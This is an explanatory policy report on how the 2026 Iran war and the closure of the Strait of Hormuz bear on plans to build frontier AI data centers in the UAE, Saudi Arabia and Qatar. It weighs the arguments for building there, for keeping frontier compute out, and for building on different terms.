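# How Middle East Conflict and Energy Shocks Could Reshape Where Frontier AI Compute Is Built

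## What frontier compute is, what the Gulf planned, and how the war ran

Frontier compute is the chips, power and buildings that companies use to train or run the most capable AI models. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar set out to host a good deal of it, with American chips, American tenants and their own money. On February 28, 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which faces all three countries across the Persian Gulf. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's shipments of oil and of liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas cooled to a liquid so tankers can carry it). As of early December 2026 the war has no settlement, and companies and governments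 are still working out how much frontier compute should be within range of Iranian missiles.

### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a large building full of computers that rely on graphics processors, or GPUs. These chips were first designed for video games and carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia is the main supplier of these chips. Its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems are meant for Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi's Stargate UAE project*.

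Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Fans can remove this heat in an ordinary data center, but AI chips sit so close together that operators often pipe liquid past them instead. Khazna, the Emirati company building Stargate UAE, chose liquid cooling for a 100-megawatt (MW) AI site in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects*. If the cooling fails, the chips have to stop, much as they would in a power cut.

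Fiber-optic cable connects thousands of chips inside a data center so that they can work on one problem. It also carries requests into the building and answers out. Much of the Gulf's outside cable lies on the seabed. In *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the cables to Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia run through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, and that the conflict has put both routes at risk.

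The same building can do two different kinds of work. One is a training run, the long computation on many linked chips that produces a model. The chips process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They have to exchange results constantly, so developers want them in one place or joined by very fast links. A fault in one part can hold up all the rest, so developers save copies of the partly trained model during the run and restart from the last copy after an interruption. Training does not need to happen near the model's users.

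Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Any one request needs only a few chips, so an operator can spread the load over many sites and, if one goes offline, send its traffic to others with spare capacity. Distance matters more for inference than for training, because a far-off data center adds delay. In both cases the model's weights are on the machines, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

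The founding announcements for the Abu Dhabi campus focus more on inference than training. In May 2025 the US government promoted the campus as a place to provide fast service to the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometers. But OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also placed the project in a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world". The same chips can answer questions one month and train a model the next if the links between them are fast enough. Much of the disagreement over the Gulf comes from people having different uses in mind.

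Developers measure a campus by the electric power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for about a million homes, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. Power is a convenient measure because it limits how many chips a site can run, and because a grid connection lasts for decades while chips become outdated in a few years.

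Power is still only a rough measure of computing capacity. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI sites, projects that the first 200 MW will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a yardstick) and cost $7.6 billion. It projects about two million H100-equivalents and a cost of $37.9 billion for the full 1 GW. Five times the power would therefore provide roughly eight times the computing, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips. Epoch AI also counts only the power that reaches the computers, not the additional power needed for cooling, while company announcements often don't specify whether their figures include cooling.

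### What the Gulf had planned by February 2026

The largest plan was the UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, during Donald Trump's visit. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) described 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. The campus was to be the largest outside the United States. It was to serve American hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and other cloud providers that the governments approve.

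The project's leader is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. A week after the unveiling, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE with G42, the software company Oracle, Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the campus, although press reports sometimes use the name for all 5 GW. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Stargate UAE will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That is about a fifth below Epoch AI's estimate. Reuters also reported that the UAE agreed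 to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centers in the United States in exchange for American technology.

When the war began, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was still under construction. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in five phases over three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that in December the head of Mubadala, a state-owned investment fund in Abu Dhabi, said more than 5,000 workers were on site and promised the first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026. The campus's other 4 GW was still under discussion. In October 2025 a G42 executive told a technology conference in Dubai that the company was "in deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about that capacity. Maccioni (2025), who reported the remark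 for Reuters, added that the deal for the campus itself was not yet final because of security concerns over the UAE's ties to China. Washington approved a first export of chips in November 2025, as Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* notes.

Saudi Arabia is pursuing AI compute through Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Before the war, Humain aimed for 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030, and Nvidia had agreed to supply it with up to 600,000 GPUs. Amazon had separately committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh. The war does not seem to have shrunk Humain's stated ambitions. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *Gulf Data Center Projects Move Ahead Despite War Risks* (2026) that in September 2026 Humain was pursuing more than 6 GW, said the work was on schedule, and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion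 from investors.

The Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, has a $20 billion data center partnership with the asset manager Brookfield, and Brookfield confirmed after the war began that it would go ahead. Because Qatar's plan is stated in dollars, it is hard to compare with the Emirati and Saudi plans, which are stated in gigawatts. CSIS puts the combined target of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8–10 GW across announced projects. That total is best read as an order of magnitude, because it depends on which end date one picks for each project, and the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's larger figure already add up to more than 11 GW.

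Announced capacity also far exceeds existing capacity. In November 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) obtained a count from the Gulf's data center trade association covering all data centers in the six Gulf monarchies. The count includes ordinary cloud and corporate data centers, so it overstates the capacity available for frontier AI. The UAE has 475.8 MW of the running capacity, and the other five states share 579.7 MW.

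| | Announced AI projects | Under construction, all data centers | Running, all data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, of which Stargate UAE is 1 GW | 416.5 MW | 475.8 MW |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain: 1.9 GW by 2030, later more than 6 GW | 485.9 MW | – |
| Qatar | $20 billion partnership with Brookfield | 51.2 MW | – |
| Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain | Outside the 8–10 GW target | 234.9 MW | – |
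| All six | 8–10 GW (UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar) | about 1.19 GW | 1,055.5 MW |

The capacity under construction is an eighth to a seventh of what governments and companies have announced, and some of it is not for AI. Khazna accounts for 360 MW of the UAE's share. That equals the combined capacity of Stargate UAE (200 MW), Ajman (100 MW) and two smaller Abu Dhabi sites on MEED's list (60 MW), so the 5 GW campus probably contributes only 200 MW to the construction total. The trade association said that new capacity in 2026 was limited, partly because of geopolitical disruption, but it still expected the sites under construction to double the Gulf market by 2027 or early 2028.

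### The war from February to December 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting nuclear and military sites, according to *Conflict With Iran* from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Iran struck back across the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz. The AWS data centers were damaged in March. After nearly six weeks, Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire, according to Bloomberg Government's April 8 report, *What We Know About the US-Iran Ceasefire* (2026). Talks in Islamabad failed, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on April 13. Trump extended the ceasefire on April 21, according to CFR's *Trump's Iran Ceasefire Has Been Extended. So Has the Hormuz Standoff* (2026).

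Israel and Iran clashed on the night of June 7 for the first time since the truce, according to Annahar's *Escalation and fragile ceasefire* (2026). Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that on June 14 Pakistan's prime minister announced an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran. The two presidents signed it on June 17. When it took effect on June 18, the United States lifted its blockade, tankers sailed through Hormuz, and negotiators had 60 days to settle the future of Iran's nuclear program, according to the Reuters report *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) in The Straits Times. Iran said it would keep issuing permits and directing traffic in the strait during that time.

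The calm lasted little more than a week. Both sides attacked over the weekend of June 27, though DW (2026) reported on June 29 that their teams still planned to meet in Qatar. Fighting resumed on July 8, and the American blockade resumed on July 14. The Journal's *A timeline of the Iran conflict and talks aimed at ending it* (2026) describes the two countries trading strikes again before the 60 days were half over.

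Another truce in August left the Hormuz standoff unchanged, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). The 60 days ran out in mid-August without a final agreement. On August 20, MacCammon's *The Iran peace deal expires* (2026) argued that the last framework restraining the standoff had gone. At the start of November, talks in Qatar revived hopes of reopening the strait, while Trump kept up the threat of new strikes, according to Euronews' *Oil slides on Hormuz deal hopes* (2026). As of early December, Hormuz remains largely shut and the second American blockade is still in force. Escalation in Yemen has also caused a crisis in the Bab al-Mandab strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, where the Gulf's other main cable route runs.

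For data center developers, the length of the war's pauses matters as much as its violence. The ceasefire that began in April held, with breaches, for three months. Epoch AI estimates that each of the first two 100 MW buildings at Stargate UAE takes about a year and a half to construct. No pause so far has lasted nearly that long, so developers in the Gulf have to plan to build while the war is unresolved.

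### How far the Abu Dhabi campus has got

G42 and its partners kept working on the campus. Al-Eqtisadiah, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that state-backed companies in the UAE continued the work after taking steps to protect their staff at the height of the war. Reuters reported on September 11 that Emirati officials now expected to spread the later phases across the country but continue the first phase at its existing site, with some added protection from air attack. In November, the trade association's count still listed the first 200 MW as due to start up before the end of the year.

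Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on December 8, 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete and that Khazna planned to deliver its Ajman site. The completion of the buildings does not establish that chips are running in them. After a hall is finished, the operator still has to bring in the racks, connect power and cooling, link the chips and test the whole system under load before the first customers' work can begin. Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 18, lists the site as under construction with zero computing power, but this is also weak evidence because the newest satellite image behind the entry dates from November 2025. The safest conclusion for early December 2026 is that the campus has two finished buildings with room for 200 MW and no confirmed frontier compute in operation.

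The first phase's visible delay was small, and the war may not have caused it. The buildings missed the third-quarter date that Mubadala's chief had given, but they met the original promise of 2026. Epoch AI's analysts, using images taken three months before the first strike, had expected both buildings to be ready in December 2026.

The next 800 MW will be a better test, since little of that work seems to have begun before the war. Published schedules differ on when Stargate UAE will reach 1 GW. A target of 250 MW per quarter, cited by Al Bayan, would get it there around the end of 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, and G42's three-year timetable from October 2025 runs to late 2028. Power supply will matter as well as construction. At its full 5 GW, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces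 its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Three views of what should happen next

Opinions on these facts fall roughly into three camps. The first would keep building in the Gulf, because it has the land, power and money that AI companies need soon. The second would keep frontier compute out of the region and put it where Iran cannot reach it. The third would build in the Gulf on different terms, with smaller and better protected sites, tighter conditions on the chips, or limits on the kind of work the sites do. The camps disagree first about whether anyone can defend a data center against drones and missiles, and whether Iran targeted data centers for reasons that would outlast this war. They also disagree about whether cheap energy outweighs the price of war-risk insurance (cover for damage by acts of war, which ordinary property policies usually exclude), and whether other countries have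 room for the same campuses. The remaining disagreements concern control. Washington decides who gets an export license, its permission to ship advanced chips to a given buyer. AI companies and the governments hosting their data centers come to depend on each other in ways that could make either side hard to refuse. If a developer trains a frontier model in the Gulf, some outside authority may need to know about the run, check how the developer is conducting it, and be able to stop it.

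## The case for continuing to build in the Gulf

People who want to keep building in the Gulf accept that Iran can hit data centers there, but argue that the region is still attractive for the same reasons as before the war. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, made the fullest version of this case in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, published in May 2026. He thinks Iran struck the AWS data centers to make investors and company boards hesitate. In his view, the strikes failed to do so because the Gulf still had the capital, energy and location that drew AI companies there, and because air defenses stopped more than 90% of the missiles and drones.

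The Middle East Institute accepts donations, publishes a list of its donors and says it keeps sole editorial control. Soliman draws on private conversations with Gulf officials and people in the industry, many of whom presumably want the projects to continue.

### Capital that can wait

Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of compute costs $30–50 billion. American hyperscalers finance gigawatt campuses at home, so he overstates his case when he writes that no other class of investor pays such sums. His stronger argument is that sovereign wealth funds can be more patient than listed companies, which have to explain a bad quarter to their shareholders. The funds invest for states that will need income after oil, so they can keep paying for a half-used campus through a war and wait decades for a return. Soliman adds that in many of the Gulf deals the host state provides the project capital, so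 the American tenant risks less of its own money.

The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds are large enough to pay for the planned computing capacity. At Soliman's price, the 8–10 GW that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan would cost between $240 billion and $500 billion. Hancock (2026), in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict*, puts the assets of the six Gulf monarchies' funds at $5.7 trillion, so the whole program would cost 4 to 9 percent of that. The war didn't stop the funds from spending. The five biggest spenders put almost $26 billion into deals from March through May 2026, and the research firm Global SWF found that the average pace was faster than in the five years before the war.

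But most of that money went to developed markets, and even the full $26 billion would not buy one gigawatt at Soliman's lowest price. The Qatar Investment Authority was the only one of the five to slow down, by about $2 billion a quarter. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which backs Humain, is turning toward its home economy, but AI is not among the six priorities Hancock lists from its new five-year strategy. The Gulf states can clearly afford the data centers, but it's less clear that they will prioritize them over everything else they want to buy.

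### Fuel at home

Soliman's second argument is that AI needs enormous amounts of electricity and the Gulf has the world's cheapest and most abundant energy. The closure of Hormuz hurts a data center less than it hurts a gas exporter, because a power station in Abu Dhabi can burn Emirati gas that doesn't need to be shipped, and the data center's output leaves by cable. According to Abigael's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told a Dubai conference in October that the UAE could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence rather than energy. Soliman thinks the shortage of Gulf fuel in Asia could even help, because if shipping fuel there is risky, there's more reason to put the industries that need it next to the wells.

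He makes one large exception. If the United States bombed Iran's power plants and Iran hit the Gulf's in return, the Gulf could lose its cheap electricity for some time. That had not happened when he wrote in May, but he didn't dismiss the possibility.

Supporters also point to the difficulty of building in the United States. Jesse Marks of the Arab Gulf States Institute cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area (*The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, 2026). A second poll found that local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Marks also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data center projects. At Davos in January, before the war, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the Abu Dhabi campus could take some of the energy burden off the United States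 (The National, 2026).

The Gulf's speed advantage was small even before the war. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) reports that connecting a 100 MW data center then took about 22 months on average in the UAE and two years in the United States. A delay of a few months would erase that lead, and the article says the war has almost certainly slowed construction.

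### Why distance matters for inference

Soliman's third argument is about latency, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometers from the Gulf and about 13,000 from Virginia, where many American data centers are located. Soliman puts the round trip between the Gulf and users in South Asia at 25–40 milliseconds, compared with 150–200 milliseconds from the US East Coast.

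These figures are plausible. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip to Mumbai takes at least 20 milliseconds from the Gulf and at least 130 from Virginia. Indirect cable routes and the equipment that forwards the traffic add the rest.

For inference, then, a site in the Gulf saves a South Asian user between 110 and 175 milliseconds each time a message goes back and forth. How much this matters depends on what the user is doing:

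- In a spoken conversation or live translation, people can notice a pause of that length.
- If a program has to call a model 100 times, waiting for each answer before the next call, the savings add up to between 11 and 17.5 seconds.
- If a model takes ten seconds to write an answer, the user gets it 1 to 2 percent sooner.

Soliman writes that in inference "response time is the product". That is true of the first two cases, but much less true of models that work on a problem for minutes before they answer.

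Latency hardly matters for training, because no user is waiting for a reply. The training data has to reach the site and the finished weights have to leave it, but an extra fifth of a second of delay makes no difference to a run that lasts weeks.

The latency argument supports building inference sites near users, which could be fairly small and spread over several places. It doesn't support training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, and the case for that has to rest on capital and energy. Soliman also compares the Gulf with Virginia, but a data center in Mumbai would be even closer to Indian users. The UAE's answer is to build links to those users. Peng Xiao said in December that the country was developing AI networks reaching as far as India, Al Bayan reported. Those networks will depend on the seabed cables surviving the war.

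### Taiwan, South Korea and Ukraine

Soliman expects the threat from Iran to draw more state investment into Gulf AI, citing three precedents. Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry during five decades under threat of Chinese invasion. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, launched a state-led drive into strategic industries after Richard Nixon signaled in 1969 that some American troops would leave. Ukraine expanded its defense-technology industry under Russian bombardment, and Western defense firms increased their work there because of the war.

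In each case a state was defending its own industry. Taiwan's government could not relocate, and its chipmakers had their engineers, suppliers and factories on the island. Foreign customers stayed because they couldn't buy the same chips elsewhere. An American company renting space in Abu Dhabi, by contrast, can run the same Nvidia chips in Texas. Even TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has opened factories in Arizona and Japan.

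The Korean case also differs because Park built up industries that could supply South Korea's military so that the country would depend less on American protection, whereas the Gulf's AI plans make its states more dependent on American chips and operators.

Ukraine is the closest match, because its industry grew during missile attacks. But Western defense firms could test and sell weapons in a country that urgently needed them, and a cloud company gains no comparable commercial benefit from operating under attack.

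G42, Humain and the governments behind them can't leave the Gulf and will probably keep building there. The precedents are good evidence about them but poor evidence about the tenants. Soliman recognizes that hyperscalers answer to shareholders and tolerate less risk than Abu Dhabi does, but replies that Gulf money reduces what they stand to lose. That money can cover the cost of a wrecked building, but it can't restore customers' service. According to a July article in Just Security, AWS servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March, and hyperscalers might hesitate to put new infrastructure in the Gulf.

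### If the United States refuses, China may sell

American officials are the main proponents of a separate argument, based on rivalry with China. Sacks made it most directly in a May 2025 interview covered by Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He said the Gulf states want AI and will buy it from someone, so rejecting them would "drive them into the arms of China" and create "a Huawei Belt and Road". Huawei is China's leading maker of telecom equipment and AI chips, and the Belt and Road is Beijing's program of building infrastructure abroad. At Davos, Sacks said the way to judge who is winning is whether the world is using American or Chinese technology in five years.

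A Middle East Institute memo (2026), published a month before the war, argues that leadership in AI depends on total compute, so the United States has to build with partners overseas to outscale China, and that the Gulf is the main place to do it. The war matters more for this argument than for Sacks's test, which counts a Gulf customer who uses American technology regardless of where the chips are. Under the memo's reasoning, only running chips count, so a data center knocked offline adds nothing to the total.

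The main objection is that China may have few AI chips to sell. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published the argument that China cannot make enough for itself, so every chip it sent to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would leave one fewer at home. If that is right, a Gulf state that Washington barred from buying American chips would mostly have to wait. The objection will weaken as Chinese factories produce more chips.

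American chips also don't push China out. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centers and telecom networks in the Gulf. It adds that cheap, open Chinese models give Gulf states another option, which a chip-based strategy may struggle to counter. Fast Company (2025) had already called the Gulf's existing ties to China a "glaring problem" with Sacks's argument. Elizabeth Dent wrote in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* (November 2026) that the UAE and Saudi Arabia still had deep relations with China while the most advanced American chips were arriving.

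American pressure has, however, worked at least once. Huawei was an important supplier to G42 until the US government forced G42 to divest, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis. This is probably the best evidence for Sacks's side, because it suggests that a Gulf company will give up Chinese partners when access to American technology depends on it.

In March 2026, Sacks made the new argument that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centers if they were serving China (Combs, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, 2026). This argument is weak because the damaged buildings belonged to Amazon, so the strikes are little evidence of who might use G42's chips.

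The administration's interest in these deals is not purely strategic. According to Just Security, the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, paid about $500 million for a share of a cryptocurrency business started by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Washington approved the first large chip exports to G42 after that purchase.

### What supporters have done

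Speaking about American technology at a think tank conference in early May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it". The UAE has mostly acted accordingly. G42 kept building at the Abu Dhabi campus through the war. In mid-November the UAE and Qatar signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

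Emirati investors are diversifying in other ways, though. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has put more money into a Paris data center built around the French AI developer Mistral, which an analysis in Just Security interprets as a way to keep options beyond American and Chinese ones. G42 has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE and plans data centers in France, Italy and Kazakhstan, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

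Brookfield has been the most outspoken foreign investor. Days after the war began, an interviewer asked its chief, Connor Teskey, whether the fighting changed its $20 billion venture with Qatar. "It does not," he said, in a clip on Dailymotion. In May, Bruce Flatt, who runs the parent company, said Brookfield was "doubling down" on the Gulf and that the best time to invest is when others won't, according to Wealth Professional's *Brookfield calls Middle East conflict a buying opportunity* (2026). Brookfield earns fees for managing other people's money and had raised $67 billion so far that year, so it had reason to sound confident. It has since announced an office in Doha, according to La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026).

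However, the venture can invest outside Qatar. Its founding announcement, Qatar Investment Authority's *Brookfield and Qai Form $20 Billion Strategic Investment Partnership for AI Infrastructure*, allows for projects in "select international markets" (Qai is the authority's AI company). MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the venture agreed to provide capital for a data center of more than 1 GW at Drax, a power station in northern England. The project would be about twenty times the size of all the data centers now under construction in Qatar combined. Brookfield can therefore keep its promise to its Qatari partner without building much within range of Iran.

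Ruth Berry, an executive at Nvidia, which sells the chips, also said in October that the company's plans in the region "have not changed", according to Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026). The consultancy DGA Group predicted on March 10, in *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers tested* (2026), that American-led investment would stay resilient over the long term and that most investors would see the risk as manageable. DGA sells advice on political risk, and its summary of the forecast names no clients. It made the prediction ten days into the war, before anyone knew that Hormuz would still be largely shut in December.

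These commitments come from host governments, financiers and a chip supplier. Soliman found in May that the big American technology companies, which would rent most of the space, were mostly silent about their plans and that some were waiting to see what happened. His industry sources said projects could speed up quickly once the outlook was clearer, and he thought much would depend on a lasting agreement between the United States and Iran.

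## The case for keeping frontier compute out of the Gulf

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case for keeping the most important AI computing out of the Gulf. Before the war, he and his colleague Chris Chivvis warned in the Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centers. Jesse Marks recalled that warning in the first days of the fighting, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*.

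Opponents of building in the Gulf argue that frontier compute is scarce and slow to replace. If a large share of it is in one place within an adversary's range, the adversary can extract concessions by threatening to attack it. The host government gains leverage too, because it can regulate the site or shut it down. They conclude that the United States should keep its most important compute at home or in allied countries that can defend it.

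### Which warnings came true

The war tested only some of these writers' warnings. A week before the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, opposed unlimited chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. They worried that American technology would leak to China, that Gulf governments would use AI for surveillance, and that the United States would come to depend on autocracies for compute as it once had for oil. They didn't mention drones or missiles, and the war provides little evidence about the risks they did raise.

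The warning about drones did much better. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE.

In CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, published on the eve of the war, Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin gave a broader warning. They expected Iran and its allies to target data centers, and the energy plants and undersea cables that serve them, much as they had targeted oil facilities. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi oil-processing plants disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. If Yacoubian and Zabin are right, air defenses around a campus can't fully protect it, because an attacker can stop its work by hitting a power station or a cable many kilometers away.

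Yacoubian and Zabin expected compute to bind the United States more tightly to the Gulf, and wanted Washington to plan for protecting it there. They didn't conclude that American companies should stay away. After the strikes, Zabin complained in a Rest of World article, republished by Scroll.in, that American leaders "have prioritised expansion over kinetic risk mitigation", meaning protection from physical attack. That complaint is about how the United States built in the Gulf, and leaves open whether it should build there.

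### Scarce chips and slow repairs

In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that every major AI company was trying to buy all the chips it could find, so sending chips to the Gulf took them from American businesses. This argument has weakened. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, naming power as his company's biggest problem. If chips in the United States have to wait for electricity, sending some of them to a site that already has it increases the total number in use.

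The claim that compute is slow to replace is better supported. In Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, Dennis Murphy, a doctoral candidate who studies technology and international security, describes commercial data centers as "large, relatively fragile" and without dedicated air defenses. Their fences and cameras guard against intruders on the ground. Much of the equipment that powers and cools the chips stands in the open. Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

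Some of that equipment takes years to get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes as long as five. An operator without spares could have thousands of undamaged chips and no way to run them. At current prices, a 100 MW site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, Stargate UAE would lose about $400 million in revenue for each month its first 200 MW was down, and about $2 billion for the full gigawatt.

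### A campus as a hostage

An adversary can also gain leverage by threatening a campus it hasn't hit. On April 3, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a video that used satellite imagery of Stargate UAE. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), he threatened to strike the site if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Winter-Levy had similarly told the Anadolu news agency that Iran's wider threats against technology companies were meant to make the war so costly for the United States and the Gulf states that they would call off their operations (The Express Tribune, *Big Tech targets in Iran war*, 2026).

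It's hard to tell whether the threat to Stargate UAE had any effect. The United States had still not bombed Iran's power plants by late May, but that could be because a ceasefire followed the video within a week, or because Iran already had far more leverage through the Strait of Hormuz. Threatening the campus also gave Iran little leverage in April, because no chips were running there yet. Iran would gain much more by threatening a finished campus that American companies and agencies relied on every day, which is a reason to decide whether to put frontier compute in the Gulf before anyone builds the later phases.

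Murphy's explanation of the March strikes supports the coercion argument less. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. Murphy thinks Iran may have struck the data centers simply "because they could be hit". If so, the strikes show that data centers are vulnerable, but not that Iran saw them as a special source of leverage. He still expects data centers to be targets in future wars.

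The risk of building in the Gulf depends on how much of the world's compute ends up there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. If so, Stargate UAE would have at most 1 percent of the total, the whole Abu Dhabi campus at most 5 percent, and the 8–10 GW that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan at most 8 to 10 percent. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, a far larger share. It is therefore a stretch for Phillips-Robins and colleagues to compare the Gulf to the "geopolitical hotspot", presumably Taiwan, from which the United States has paid heavily to bring chipmaking home.

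Losing a site with a small share of the world's compute could still set back a single developer. A site with 1 percent of the total might be the only one with enough linked chips for a company to train its next model. If Iran knocked out that site, the company could resume training from a saved copy only if another cluster of similar size were available.

Inference is easier to move than training. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* reports that the cloud systems that kept running during the March strikes were the most widely distributed, not the most heavily fortified. The case against the Gulf is therefore much stronger for training than for inference.

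### What the host gains

A government with data centers on its soil can tax them, inspect them and require their operators to take local partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the power that the oil exporters' group OPEC has over energy. They think even a single-digit percentage would let the host cause real harm if it could credibly take that share offline. The full Abu Dhabi campus could hold a share that large.

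Yacoubian and Zabin point out that the comparison with oil has limits. Compute depends on chips, software, energy and buildings, and no single Gulf country controls all of them. They think this makes an oil-style embargo much harder, although each input can still become a point of pressure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also accept that a host country doesn't automatically control the models on its soil, and that a model running there falls behind if its developer stops updating it. A Gulf government that shut down an American tenant would be left with an expensive empty building, and in Abu Dhabi, G42 has paid for that building.

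This leverage is untested because, as of early December 2026, the campus has no confirmed frontier compute in operation. The UAE's leverage could also combine with Iran's. If Iran threatened the UAE over the campus, the UAE could press Washington for concessions, which would be harder to refuse if American companies needed the site.

### No chips, or no frontier training

Keeping frontier compute out of the Gulf can mean either of two policies. The strong form would allow no frontier chips there. The weak form would allow chips but ban frontier training and cap the region's share of the world's compute.

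The United States came closest to a complete ban in late 2023, when the Biden administration cut off exports of advanced chips to the Gulf over Saudi and Emirati ties to China. It later allowed some exports. A complete ban would leave Iran no frontier compute in the Gulf to threaten, and it would be relatively easy to verify, since inspectors would only have to establish whether the chips are there. But Washington approved exports to G42 and Humain in late 2025, and the most advanced chips were arriving by November 2026. A ban would now mean breaking agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

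Winter-Levy supports a weak form of this case. In a 2025 essay, he and Phillips-Robins proposed letting American companies build some data centers with local partners such as G42, but barring those companies from moving their "largest, most sophisticated operations" abroad. Emirati companies would have received only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In an interview after the March strikes, Winter-Levy said that some construction in the Gulf was inevitable and even big facilities there were acceptable, but that the most critical clusters should probably go elsewhere.

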